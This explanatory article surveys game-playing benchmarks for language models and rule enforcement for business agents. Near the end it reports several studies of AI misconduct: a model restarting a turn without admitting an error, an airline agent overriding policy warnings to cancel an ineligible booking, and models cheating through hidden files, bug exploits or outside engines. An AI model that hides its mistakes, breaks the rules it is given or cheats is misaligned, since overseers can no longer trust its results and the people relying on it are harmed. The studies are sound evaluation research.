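Suppose two players each make illegal moves 5% of the time, so their true legality is 95%. The judge misses 5% of the first player's illegal moves and records a legality of 95.25%. The second player misunderstands the same rules as the judge, so the judge misses half of that player's illegal moves and records a legality of 97.5%. The second player appears to make about half as many errors as the first only because it shares the judge's misunderstandings.

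According to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, a single model could be both the Dungeon Master and one of the heroes in the D&D simulations, so it could judge its own moves. If that model has a spell's range wrong, it may cast the spell too far as the hero and then approve it as the Dungeon Master, unless the software checks the distance.

There is less evidence about judging by a related model than by the same model. Earlier research that Epstein reviews found that models tend to prefer their own writing, and more so when they are better at recognising it. But Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that judges were easier to fool with text from their own company's models, after adjusting for each writer's persuasiveness and each judge's strictness. In *GENSTRAT*, judges from different companies agreed as closely as judges from the same company. However, they were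 rating players' reasoning rather than the legality of moves, and agreement between judges can come from shared errors.

Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish that *m* is small. The tester has to measure *m* for each player by comparing the judge's rulings on a sample of that player's moves with correct rulings. Where the rules are exact, an engine can supply the correct rulings, or a model can write a checker in code that at least rules the same way every time. Where the rules are looser, as with some card interactions that language models judge in Magic: The Gathering, people who know the game have to mark the sample. They should do so without seeing the player's explanations, since a bad argument might persuade them too.

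## Magic: The Gathering with and without a rules engine

Hobbyists have built both rule-enforced and free-form tests for the card game Magic: The Gathering. Each player usually starts with 20 life points and a shuffled deck, called a library. Players draw cards and play lands, which produce the mana they use to cast creatures and other spells. They cannot see each other's hands.

Magic has tens of thousands of cards, and many of them alter the rules. Maelstrom Archangel, for example, lets its owner cast a spell for free whenever it damages the opposing player in combat. *UrzaGPT* (2025), which trained a language model to pick cards for a Magic deck, points out that much of the complexity of such games lies in the cards' wording. A language model can read that wording directly, whereas a rules engine needs a programmer to turn each card into code.

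### Playing on XMage

Volunteers have done this work in XMage, a free program that enforces the rules for more than 28,000 cards, according to GregorStocks. GregorStocks's *mage-bench*, which began in February 2026, has language models play each other in XMage. It uses XMage's server without changing its code and gives each model the same information a human player would get.

A model calls `pass_priority` to advance the game to its next decision, and the harness returns the available options. The model then picks one with `choose_action`. When it may cast a spell, it sees only the cards it can legally play with its current mana. It can look up a card's text, but it gets no rulebook. GregorStocks says that models have picked up the rules "by osmosis" from the internet, which they could not have done with TCG-Bench's invented cards.

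A game between Kimi K2 and a MiniMax model, logged in mage-bench's *KimiK2 Philo (Sultai Midrange) vs MiniMx Folksy (Orzhov Midrange)* (2026), shows how much the engine does for a player. Kimi K2 cast a creature with "cascade", an ability that makes the player turn over cards from the library until a spell with a lower mana cost appears, lets the player cast that spell without spending mana, and puts the other cards on the bottom. XMage handled all of these steps, and Kimi K2 only had to decide whether to cast the spell.

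The spell Birthing Ritual let Kimi K2 swap a creature for another costing at most 1 mana more. The creature cost 3, so the limit was 4. Kimi K2 calculated a limit of 3, apparently because it added 1 to the creature's power instead of its cost. XMage offered every creature up to the correct limit, so the mistake didn't change Kimi K2's options.

The MiniMax model made a more basic mistake when it misunderstood why it had to discard a card. It had asked the harness to pass until its own turn, but the harness didn't stop until the end of that turn, when the model had played nothing and held eight cards. Magic's hand limit is seven, so XMage required it to discard one. The model concluded that its opponent had forced the discard, and it discarded a card called Thoughtseize. Kimi K2 later saw the card in the discard pile and concluded that the MiniMax model had cast it on itself. Both models were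 wrong, but the game continued without an illegal move.

### Ratings and blunders

mage-bench's *Scoring* gives each model a rating of 1600 to start with and updates it after every two-player game:

New rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. Each two-player format has its own rules about which cards players may use and its own ratings, and a combined rating covers all of these formats. Commander, a format for four players, has no ratings.

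The second season had 214 games and 36 models, according to GregorStocks in *LLM Benchmark Results*. Each model played no more than about 12 rated games on average. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1747 points, followed by GPT-5.2 with 1737, GPT-5.3 Codex with 1728, Gemini 3 Pro with 1722 and DeepSeek V3.2 with 1696. These ratings are so close that a single win by Gemini 3 Pro over Claude Opus 4.6 would have put Gemini ahead.

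mage-bench's *About the Project* says that "even frontier models play pretty bad Magic" and that the project aims to compare models, not to build a strong player. In the February discussion of the project, GregorStocks doubted that language models could beat even very basic decision-tree programs. A former competitive player who looked at some of the games thought the play was too poor for the results to be valid. These opinions concern models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

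XMage comes with a computer player, and mage-bench has an even simpler automatic one. Either could serve as a baseline in the ratings.

To find out more than who won, mage-bench has Claude Opus review each decision where the player had a real choice. Claude labels mistakes as minor, moderate or major, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, and the "blunder index" is the total weight divided by the number of turns. GregorStocks said in February that he usually agreed with the reviews, but the project's description calls them "currently pretty unreliable". In the Kimi K2 game, for instance, the MiniMax model took back a card on the turn it won, and Claude questioned the choice because another card would have been more useful on the next turn.

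### A spell without a target

A more serious problem appears in mage-bench's *Opus Teach (Rainbow + Wizards) vs GPT52 Philo (Chandra + Goblins)* (2026), the log of a game that GPT-5.2 lost to a Claude Opus model. GPT-5.2 had 8 life left, enough mana for two of the three spells in its hand, and good reason to kill Talrand, an opposing creature that kept producing more creatures. GPT-5.2 chose Flames of the Firebrand, which deals 3 damage divided among up to three targets.

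When XMage prompted GPT-5.2 to choose the spell's targets, the model called `pass_priority` instead, which returned it to the list of playable cards with the spell still in its hand. It did this at least four times in one turn. It once sent Talrand's ID, but the harness rejected the answer because the current prompt was for a card to play. GPT-5.2 lost on the next turn without having cast any of the three spells.

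The reviewer described these attempts as timeouts and recorded at least seven major blunders for that turn. The game lasted 17 turns between the two players, so these seven alone would add 7 × 4 / 17, or about 1.65, to the blunder index, compared with about 0.24 for a single major blunder.

GPT-5.2 was probably right to try to kill Talrand, since the reviewer wanted it to do the same. It failed to operate the harness, which a win-loss record or a blunder count would make look like bad play. The harness's design may have contributed to the failure. Each request for targets came with a hint that `pass_priority` would "continue", and in the earlier game, the same command had brought up a list of targets for Kimi K2.

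### Pullara's experience without an engine

In the same February discussion, the programmer Sam Pullara, posting as spullara, described testing models without a rules engine. The models had to understand the rules and play correctly by themselves, with a third model as judge. He linked to his code, mtgeval, and called even the best models "really terrible" at the game. The judge helped, he wrote, but was "wrong a lot of the time", and he thought the models would probably be a lot better if a program enforced the rules strictly. GregorStocks replied that this was why mage-bench used XMage.

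Pullara had firsthand experience of the problem, but he gave no figures, and his remark about enforcement was a prediction. mage-bench only partly supports that prediction. XMage lets models finish legal games, but GregorStocks still found the play poor.

### Playing with only a library

MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (June 2026) also has no rules engine. A program stores the library and lets the model draw the top card, return a card to the bottom or shuffle. The model must track everything else, including its hand, its mana and the cards on the table. The library is the only part a model couldn't manage alone, because the card order has to be random and hidden from the player.

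The model plays out a deck's turns one after another, apparently without a real opponent. GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, then checks whether the turns were legal and scores them. These are the results, with the average cost of each turn the model attempted:

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 95.4 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5, medium | 90.3 | $0.30 |
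| GPT-5.4, medium | 88.6 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 85.7 | $0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 85.0 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 84.5 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 79.6 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, medium | 68.2 | $0.01 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, medium | 60.9 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 60.1 | $0.03 |
| Grok 4.3, medium | 59.7 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6, medium | 43.0 | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 39.8 | $0.19 |
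| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 26.6 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 12.8 | $0.01 |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of its family, beat GPT-5.4 mini and scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The scores may therefore depend heavily on how carefully a model uses the library commands, not just on how well it knows Magic.

Some models made mistakes and then reported them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly put a card back in the library. GPT-5.5, at its low setting, used an effect called "discover", which works much like cascade, and did not return the leftover cards to the library. Kimi K2 could not make the second mistake when it used cascade on XMage, because the engine returned the cards.

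Claude Fable 5, by contrast, misused one of the library commands and then tried to restart the turn without mentioning the mistake, which the judge caught later. Restarting the turn in text would not by itself undo the earlier commands' changes to the library. On XMage, a player can't restart a turn by describing it again, so a game there would not have tested whether the model would admit the mistake. MTG Auto Deck presents these as single examples, without rates, so they can't show which models are more likely to report their errors.

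### Does a strong player need an engine?

MTG Auto Deck deliberately omits a rules engine. It argues that a model smart enough to play Magic well is also smart enough to follow the rules without help, so an engine would improve the worst results but not the overall quality of play.

Planning a good turn does take some knowledge of the rules, because a player has to work out what each card would do. But a player can know the rules well and still make mistakes, as DeepSeek-R1 did in chess. GPT-5.5 mishandled the discover mechanic at its low setting, although it came first at its medium setting.

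In Chinese chess, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won almost as often without the board updates and commands as with them, which gives some support to the claim that an engine helps only with the worst results. However, a rules engine still checked their moves, so an illegal move could not spoil the position. In Magic without an engine, a player who forgets to return cards to the library makes every later draw come from the wrong set of cards. The "worst results" therefore include bad turns by good models, and preventing those turns would also raise the good models' average.

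An engine can also make a strong model's results worse. Without one, GPT-5.2 could have written that Flames of the Firebrand dealt 2 damage to Talrand and 1 to another creature, and continued playing. The author may be right that an engine wouldn't improve the best play, but awkward software could be part of the reason.

### GPT-5.5 as player and judge

The benchmark also depends on the judge being right. Its author found in testing that models were much better at deciding whether a turn was legal than at playing a legal turn, but gave no error rates. This is compatible with Pullara's complaint, because a judge can be much better than the players and still often be wrong. The two also wrote four months apart, probably about different models.

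GPT-5.5 judged its own turns, so it may have missed errors caused by its own misunderstandings of the cards. If we treat the scores, purely for illustration, as percentages of legal turns, the error rate was 4.6% for GPT-5.5 at medium and 9.7% for Claude Fable 5. The true error rates could be equal if GPT-5.5 caught all of Claude's errors but missed just over half of its own.

It isn't clear that this happened. At the low setting, GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5, and a strong bias towards its own play should have helped it there too. Self-judging also can't plausibly explain the gap of more than 80 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The order of the top few models is doubtful, but the difference between the top and bottom is probably real, at least for this task.

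### An experiment that would settle it

Claude Opus 4.6 led mage-bench's second season, and Claude Opus 4.8 came near the bottom of MTG Bench. This difference doesn't show that Claude needs a rules engine, because the benchmarks tested different Claude versions with different decks and scored them differently. Mage-bench rates models on beating other models, while MTG Bench uses a judge's opinion of single turns. If every model improved equally, mage-bench's ratings would stay about the same, but MTG Bench's scores would rise.

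Both are also hobby projects. Their public logs are good evidence that particular errors happen, but their rankings are weak evidence about which model is better. Neither project has run the same models with and without an engine.

A fair experiment would give one model the same decks, shuffled in the same order, under three conditions. In the first, XMage would list the playable cards. In the second, it would reject illegal actions but give no list. In the third, the model would play the turn alone, with only the library commands, and the experimenter would replay its actions in XMage afterwards to find illegal ones.

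XMage's computer player could then finish each game from the position the model had reached, playing both sides. It would be equally weak in every arrangement, so the share of games won would roughly measure how good the model's turns were. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 60%, the experimenter would need about 385 turns per arrangement. At GPT-5.5's price on MTG Bench, those turns would cost about $40 per arrangement.

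The results should appear twice, once with illegal turns counted as losses and once with those turns excluded. If MTG Auto Deck is right, the engine would make little difference to a strong model either way. If Pullara's prediction holds for strong models too, they would do clearly better with the engine when illegal turns count as losses. If that advantage disappears when those turns are excluded, the engine would be improving the model's reliability but not its strategy.

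## Language models that write their own rule checkers

Volunteers wrote XMage's code for Magic cards by hand. A language model can also turn a game's rules into code, then play while that code checks its moves. This is enforced play, but the model wrote some of the enforcement itself.

Writing its own rule checker could help a model that knows a rule but doesn't always apply it, like DeepSeek-R1 in chess. Code applies a rule the same way every turn, so the model only has to get it right once, but any mistake it makes in the rule will also be repeated every turn.

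### Learning from rejected moves

For their AutoHarness system, Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two Python functions for each game. The first, `propose_action`, suggests a move, and the second, `is_legal_action`, checks whether a move is legal. Both functions receive only the text a player would see, so they have to parse the position from the printed board.

The model improves the functions in rounds:

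1. The current code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. Play stops if the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. The system collects up to five of the failed moves, with the error messages.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a description of the game, the old code and the failures, and writes a new version.
4. The new version's score is the share of its moves that are legal. Training ends when a version scores 100% or time runs out.

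A new version may be worse than the old one, so the system keeps them all in a tree, where each version branches off from the one it was based on. It chooses which version to revise next by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each version from a distribution based on that version's score, then revises the one with the highest number. The system revises good versions most often, but it still occasionally revises a weaker one with a different approach.

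The finished code can work in three ways. As a filter, it generates legal moves for the model to rank. As a verifier, it checks the model's chosen move and, if the move fails, prompts the model again with a warning. As a policy, it chooses every move without a language model. Lou and colleagues mostly tested the verifier.

### A missing rule in checkers

Suppose that a model writes this function for checkers:

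```python
def is_legal_action(board, action):
    return is_step(board, action) or is_jump(board, action)
```

Here `is_step` tests for a diagonal move to a neighbouring square, and `is_jump` tests for a capture, in which a piece jumps over an enemy piece. This reasonable-looking function omits the rule that a player who can capture must do so.

White has pieces on c3 and g3, Black has a piece on d4, and e5 is empty. The code proposes moving from g3 to h4. This is a proper diagonal step, so the function returns True, but the game rejects the move because White has to jump from c3 over d4 to e5.

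The model now sees the board, the failed move and the error message. Since `is_legal_action` approved an illegal move, the system asks the model to revise both functions. If it had correctly returned False, only `propose_action` would need revising. A corrected version might be:

```python
def is_legal_action(board, action):
    if can_jump(board):
        return is_jump(board, action)
    return is_step(board, action)
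```

This kind of feedback catches code that allows illegal moves, but usually misses code that rejects legal ones. Suppose that `is_step` also omits the rule that kings can move backwards. The function then returns False for a king's legal retreat, but this doesn't lead to an illegal move, so the system has no failure to learn from unless the retreat was the only legal move left. The code could still score 100%, so a perfect score shows that the code's moves are legal, but not that it allows every legal move.

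### Results in TextArena

Lou and colleagues used 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena and removed the lists of available moves that some games print. They excluded nine games in which players answer in free text, such as Mafia and Codenames, so the results don't cover rules about meaning, such as those for Codenames clues. The 145 games include 13 versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

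In the final test, the code for each game played ten runs of up to 1,000 moves and made no illegal moves. Writing the code had taken one call to the model for each of 36 games and 64 calls for chess. The average was 14.5 calls across the 32 games that Lou and colleagues used for their later tests.

Even with the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash made illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, a larger version of the 8-puzzle, 96.6% of its moves were legal with the verifier and 84.7% without. If errors were independent, the verifier would raise the model's chance of making 40 legal moves in a row from about 0.1% to 25%. The remaining errors may have occurred because the model tried kinds of illegal move that the code had never proposed in training, so the verifier had not been trained to reject them.

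In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no checker, so this doesn't show that the smaller model was the better strategist. Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker also won 64.8% of matches against the same model without one, which is a fairer measure of the checker's effect.

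These are the average rewards in the 16 one-player games, where 1 is the maximum:

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Code-only policy | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with checker | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

The code-only policy costs almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. But unlike GPT-5.2, the policy had a long training period, averaging 89.4 rounds per game, in which its score also depended on the reward at the end of the game.

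The policy's lead also depends on one game, Peg Jump, where it scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429 at high reasoning. Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2 would be ahead by about 0.01. About 22% of GPT-5.2's moves in Peg Jump were illegal, so a checker might have helped it as well. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

### Writing the whole game

A checker covers only *L(s)*, the set of legal moves. A model can also write the transition function *T*, the observations and the scoring, which together make a complete simulator. A planning program can use this simulator to look ahead. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested this approach on ten games, four of which they invented.

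Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the simulator's code from the written rules and records of five games played at random. Each recorded move became a set of tests. Given the same position and move, the simulator had to produce the same legal moves, next position and rewards. When a test failed, the model received the error and revised its code, for up to 500 calls.

The language model had no further role once the simulator was ready. A standard planner, Monte Carlo tree search, ran 1,000 simulations before each move, trying promising moves more often as results came in. In games with hidden cards, the planner also needed a function that guessed what the player couldn't see. To test a guess, the researchers ran it through the simulator and checked whether it reproduced what the player had seen.

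The planner played 200 matches of each game against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly and did not receive a list of legal ones. A player that failed to give a legal move forfeited the match. The last five games in the table have hidden information.

| Game | Calls to write simulator | Accuracy on new games | Planner's result | Gemini's forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 100% | Drew 97.5%, won the rest | 0 |
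| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100% | Won 100% | 3 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 2.4 | 100% | Won 91% | 0 |
| Small chess variant (new) | 5.2 | 100% | Won 100% | 189 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 99.9% | Won 100% | 200 |
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% | Ahead on average, but variable | 0 |
| Quadranto (new) | 6.0 | 100% | Won 83% | 16 |
| Bargaining | 23.0 | 98.3% | Average payoff 8.9, against 4.0 | 1 |
| Hand of War (new) | 144.0 | 98.1% | Won 34%, lost 59% | 16 |
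| Gin rummy | 500.0 | 74.6% | Far ahead | 199 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method beats or matches Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. The results support this, but the wins came about in different ways. In Connect Four, the planner won nearly every match through normal play. In backgammon, it won every match because Gemini made an illegal move or gave no valid answer, so those matches give almost no evidence about the planner's strategy.

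In gin rummy, the model-written simulator was wrong about a quarter of the time, perhaps because the scoring has so many steps. The agent that planned with it forfeited 94% of its matches against a planner that used the game's real code, but it beat Gemini because Gemini nearly always forfeited first.

Playing against the real code is a harder test of a simulator. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won any of the five games that have no hidden information. But in their detailed results, the planner using the model-written simulator lost 92% to 93% of its backgammon matches, even though the simulator had been 99.9% accurate.

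The researchers also tried a harder version in which the example games never revealed the hidden cards. In bargaining, the share of guesses that fitted the player's observations in new games fell from 100% to 67%, but the planner still did at least as well as Gemini. In gin rummy, the planner now forfeited 76% of the matches in which it moved second.

### Checker or simulator?

Lou and colleagues argue that writing a complete simulator is "unnecessarily onerous" for complex games where a fairly simple strategy is enough. Gin rummy supports this, since a legality checker wouldn't need to score a finished hand.

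In simple games, however, the simulators took fewer calls to write. Connect Four took an average of 2 calls for the simulator and 10 for the rule checker, and tic-tac-toe took 2 and 4. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a stronger model wrote the simulators and saw complete examples of correct play, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the rule checkers and learned mainly from its failures. The number of calls needed for a rule checker also varies a lot by chance. Standard chess took 64, but a variant labelled "long" took only 16.

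A simulator is useful mainly because it lets a planner look ahead. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini wrote a simulator for Connect Four, and a planner using it won 29 of 30 games against the same model playing directly. The model made no illegal moves when playing directly, so a rule checker would not have helped it.

With a verifier, the language model still has to choose each move, which costs money every turn but lets it apply its knowledge of strategy. A mistake in the verifier's code can affect only which moves the verifier accepts, while a mistake in a simulator can distort every plan that depends on it.

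### A rule that the tests never reached

Aguilar Martín showed how an agent can lose even when its simulator passes all its tests. He took the small chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues had invented and added a tiebreak: after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more material wins. He left this rule out of the instructions.

The tiebreak decides about half of the games between competent planners but only 2.5% of random games. Since the tests came from about 40 random games, they could easily miss it. If a rule matters in a share *r* of random games, the chance that *N* independent games never reveal it is

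(1 − *r*)ᴺ

For this rule, the chance is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. A 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once would require roughly 117 random games.

Nine of the 20 simulators that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from the incomplete rules passed every test. A planner that used them scored 34.5% against one that used the true rules, but it would have scored about 50% if the simulators had been as good as the true rules. Aguilar Martín estimates that the missing tiebreak alone lowers the score by about 9 percentage points, so the simulators probably had other faults.

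More examples didn't solve the problem. Nearly every sample of 200 random games included the tiebreak, but GPT-5.4 mini and a larger model from the same family each failed all 20 attempts to code the rule. When given the rule in words, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly, which Aguilar Martín calls "translation, not inference".

That description may not fit newer models. GPT-6 Astra has worked out the unwritten rules of nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, it could choose its own experiments there, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of examples. Testing a simulator on games between good planners, as well as on games played with random moves, would at least show that something was missing.

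### Engines written from the rules alone

AutoHarness and the Code World Models both relied on feedback from a correct engine. The finished code therefore shows that a model can revise a program until it matches the engine. This takes some understanding of the rules, particularly when the first version works, but it isn't the same as learning a game from its rulebook. To test that ability, researchers have to withhold the engine until the code is finished.

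In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had three language models write programs that enforce the rules of 12 board games. They changed the names of the games and pieces so that the models would be less likely to recall existing code. The models wrote 108 programs without any feedback, and the researchers then played them to look for errors, finding none in 38.9% of the programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with no errors found in 20 of its 36 programs. Most programs for the game of checkers ignored the forced-capture rule, even though the instructions stated it. The true error rates may be higher, because playing a few rounds by hand can easily miss an error in a rarely used rule.

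A program can also run without errors but get the game's rules wrong. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, asked models to write seven games in one attempt. GPT-4o's programs passed 98.4% of the tests of basic structure and 84.6% of the tests using random play, but only 33.8% of the tests of rule-following and 14.0% of those on hidden information.

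Serapio and colleagues had no correct engine for some of these games, so a stronger language model wrote the rule tests. They acknowledge that these tests may contain mistakes, so a correct program could fail them. They didn't test whether a program leaks hidden information to a player. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues automatically check for such leaks in functions that guess an opponent's hidden cards.

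GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models, but *GENSTRAT* provides some newer evidence. To check their engine, the researchers had a language model rebuild each of 50 card games from the rulebook alone. When they planted 68 harmful rule changes in the engine, comparing it with the rebuilt games exposed 66. But on the 50 unaltered games, the comparison raised 82 warnings, and most turned out to be errors in the rebuilt version. A second engine written from the rulebook is therefore useful for finding disagreements, as long as someone else decides which version is right.

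*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter test to current coding agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It uses 100 game designs and judges whether the agent's program satisfies or violates each written rule, so code that runs well can't make up for a missing rule.

Even a detailed specification may not be enough for agents to write a correct engine for a large commercial game. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), agents wrote an engine for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online card game, using data from the game's own files. The engine covers all 978 objects in one version of the game and can play a complete game in about 5 milliseconds. But when the agents replayed live games in it, they found 46 errors in the rules and card data. The person supervising them also had to settle questions about the game's mechanics in about 5% of 418 messages.

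## From games to work: rules that software enforces and rules it does not

In most workplaces, software enforces some of the rules, but in few does it enforce all of them. A payment system may block an overdraft whatever command it receives, but a shop's 30-day limit on refunds may exist only in a policy document. If the refund command still works on day 31, an agent has to know the rule, check the date and refuse the customer. The overdraft block is like a rule in a game engine, and the refund limit is like a rule in free-form play. An agent may meet both kinds in one conversation.

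### What an airline's software checks

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench, a benchmark that combines rules that software enforces with rules it does not. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy and commands for reading and changing the company's records. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state.

The successor, τ²-bench, has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the agent must refuse the request in 24 of the airline tasks and act in the other 26. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the telecom tasks require some commands that only the customer can run, so the agent has to talk the customer through them.

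The commands enforce some rules but not others. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that the retail commands block a repeat of any operation that the policy permits only once per order. The airline's commands reject a payment that doesn't match the total price, but they will cancel any reservation. The written policy allows a customer to cancel only if the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the ticket is business class, the customer has insurance, or the airline has cancelled a flight. The policy includes two warnings that the booking software doesn't check these conditions.

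The scoring also misses some violations. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy, but the final database is the same as if it had asked. Some of the original answer keys were also wrong. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including contradictions of the policy. In one task, the reference solution cancelled a reservation that met none of the four conditions, so an agent that followed the rules lost the point.

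Current scores are high on the older tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led τ-bench retail with 91.9% in August 2026, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*. It also led τ²-bench telecom with 99.3% in May, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which listed 30 models with an average score of 78.6%. The newer τ³-bench looks harder. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored highest of the four models in LLM Stats' *tau3 bench* in June, with 72.9%. All three lists predate the models released since September.

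### Succeeding every time

A company that runs an agent all day needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly at the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *c*. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over all tasks. For a task at which an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%, although the ordinary success rate is 75%.

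Unlike the clean-game formula, pass^k doesn't require every attempt to have the same chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% in retail, but its pass^8 depends heavily on how its failures are spread across tasks. It would be 0.919⁸, or 51%, if every task had the same 91.9% chance of success, and 91.9% if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the others.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt, but its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, that chance would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Such failures are easier to manage than random ones, because a company can find the difficult tasks and give them to people.

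### Adding the missing checks

Zhang and colleagues had a model turn the airline policy into 16 software rules. They then tested Qwen3-235B without the rules and with the rules used in three different ways. The agent had the full written policy in every test. Each row covers 100 conversations.

| Help with the rules | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 39% | 26 |
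| Relevant facts and rules shown with each record | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent could override | 49% | 8 |
| Forbidden changes blocked | 54% | 0 |

All three kinds of help improved on the written policy alone, but their pass rates are too close to rank them. Showing the agent the relevant facts helped about as much as blocking its mistakes, so many of its breaches probably came from failing to look up facts or apply them.

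The overridden warnings are harder to explain that way. The software displayed the broken rule and the reason, and in eight cases the agent repeated the command anyway. In one case, the agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify, then wrote that it would cancel "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

Blocking made no clear difference to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of tasks without the checks and 75.5% with them. Its pass^4 was 56% without them and 52% with them. It attempted a forbidden change in only 3.5% of its conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its wrongful changes were permitted actions with the wrong flight, payment or passenger details, which an eligibility rule can't prevent. As in chess, enforcement helps most when illegal attempts are the main limit on the agent's performance.

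A language model can introduce mistakes when it writes the checks, just as it can when it writes a game engine. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that converts written policies into checks. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every command until the user had logged in, including the two commands that log the user in. After simple tests, 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop were repaired or rejected.

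With the corrected rules, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3% figure assumes a strict reading of the requirement for customer confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The agent, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, also made fewer airline changes with the checks, 116 instead of 353, but its task success didn't fall.

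### Unable or unwilling

An agent may break a rule because it can't apply it, but it may also break a rule that it is able to apply. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested only whether models could apply rules, since they gained no advantage from a wrong answer. It gave them the real rules for airline baggage fees, US income tax and trades between NBA teams, along with 816 problems to work out.

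Without a worked example, the best model, o1-preview, calculated 54% of the easiest airline bills correctly and 21% of the hardest. GPT-4o got 2% of the easiest right and none of the hardest. On the easiest bills, GPT-4o correctly applied 86% of the rules it used, but it used only 62% of the relevant ones, so leaving rules out was a larger problem than misapplying them. The published results cover only models from 2024, so they don't show how well current models perform.

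A game that enforces its rules can't test whether an agent is willing to cheat, since an agent that would cheat if it could may leave the same record as one that never would. Testing for that requires making cheating possible and advantageous. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 games from TextArena. The games still ran on their usual code, but the agent also had access to files that could give it an unfair advantage, such as a hidden solution or the opponent's instructions. A program recorded whether the agent exploited them, so the researchers didn't need a judge.

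The 12 models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs, each of up to three games. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%. These averages count exploiting a bug in the game's code as cheating, though some players would call it fair because the program permits it. Bug exploitation had the highest rate of any category, 34.8%. Without it, the overall average is 11.3%.

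Roth and colleagues also varied the instructions for five of the models. Telling them to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it further, but not to zero. Harder games generally led to more cheating. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure.

### Newer agents and a plain instruction

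*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in ten kinds of task. In the board games, agents started from favourable chess or Go positions, and the prompt described the setting as a tournament to evaluate their playing. The agents could get help from a strong engine, which the prompt didn't explicitly forbid. Phan and colleagues counted any attempt to get outside help or tamper with the game as cheating. In the business tasks, the agents could find and copy a competitor's finished work.

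| Agent | Board games | Business documents | Average of ten categories | Average with "Don't cheat!" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 11% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 45% | 39% | 17% |
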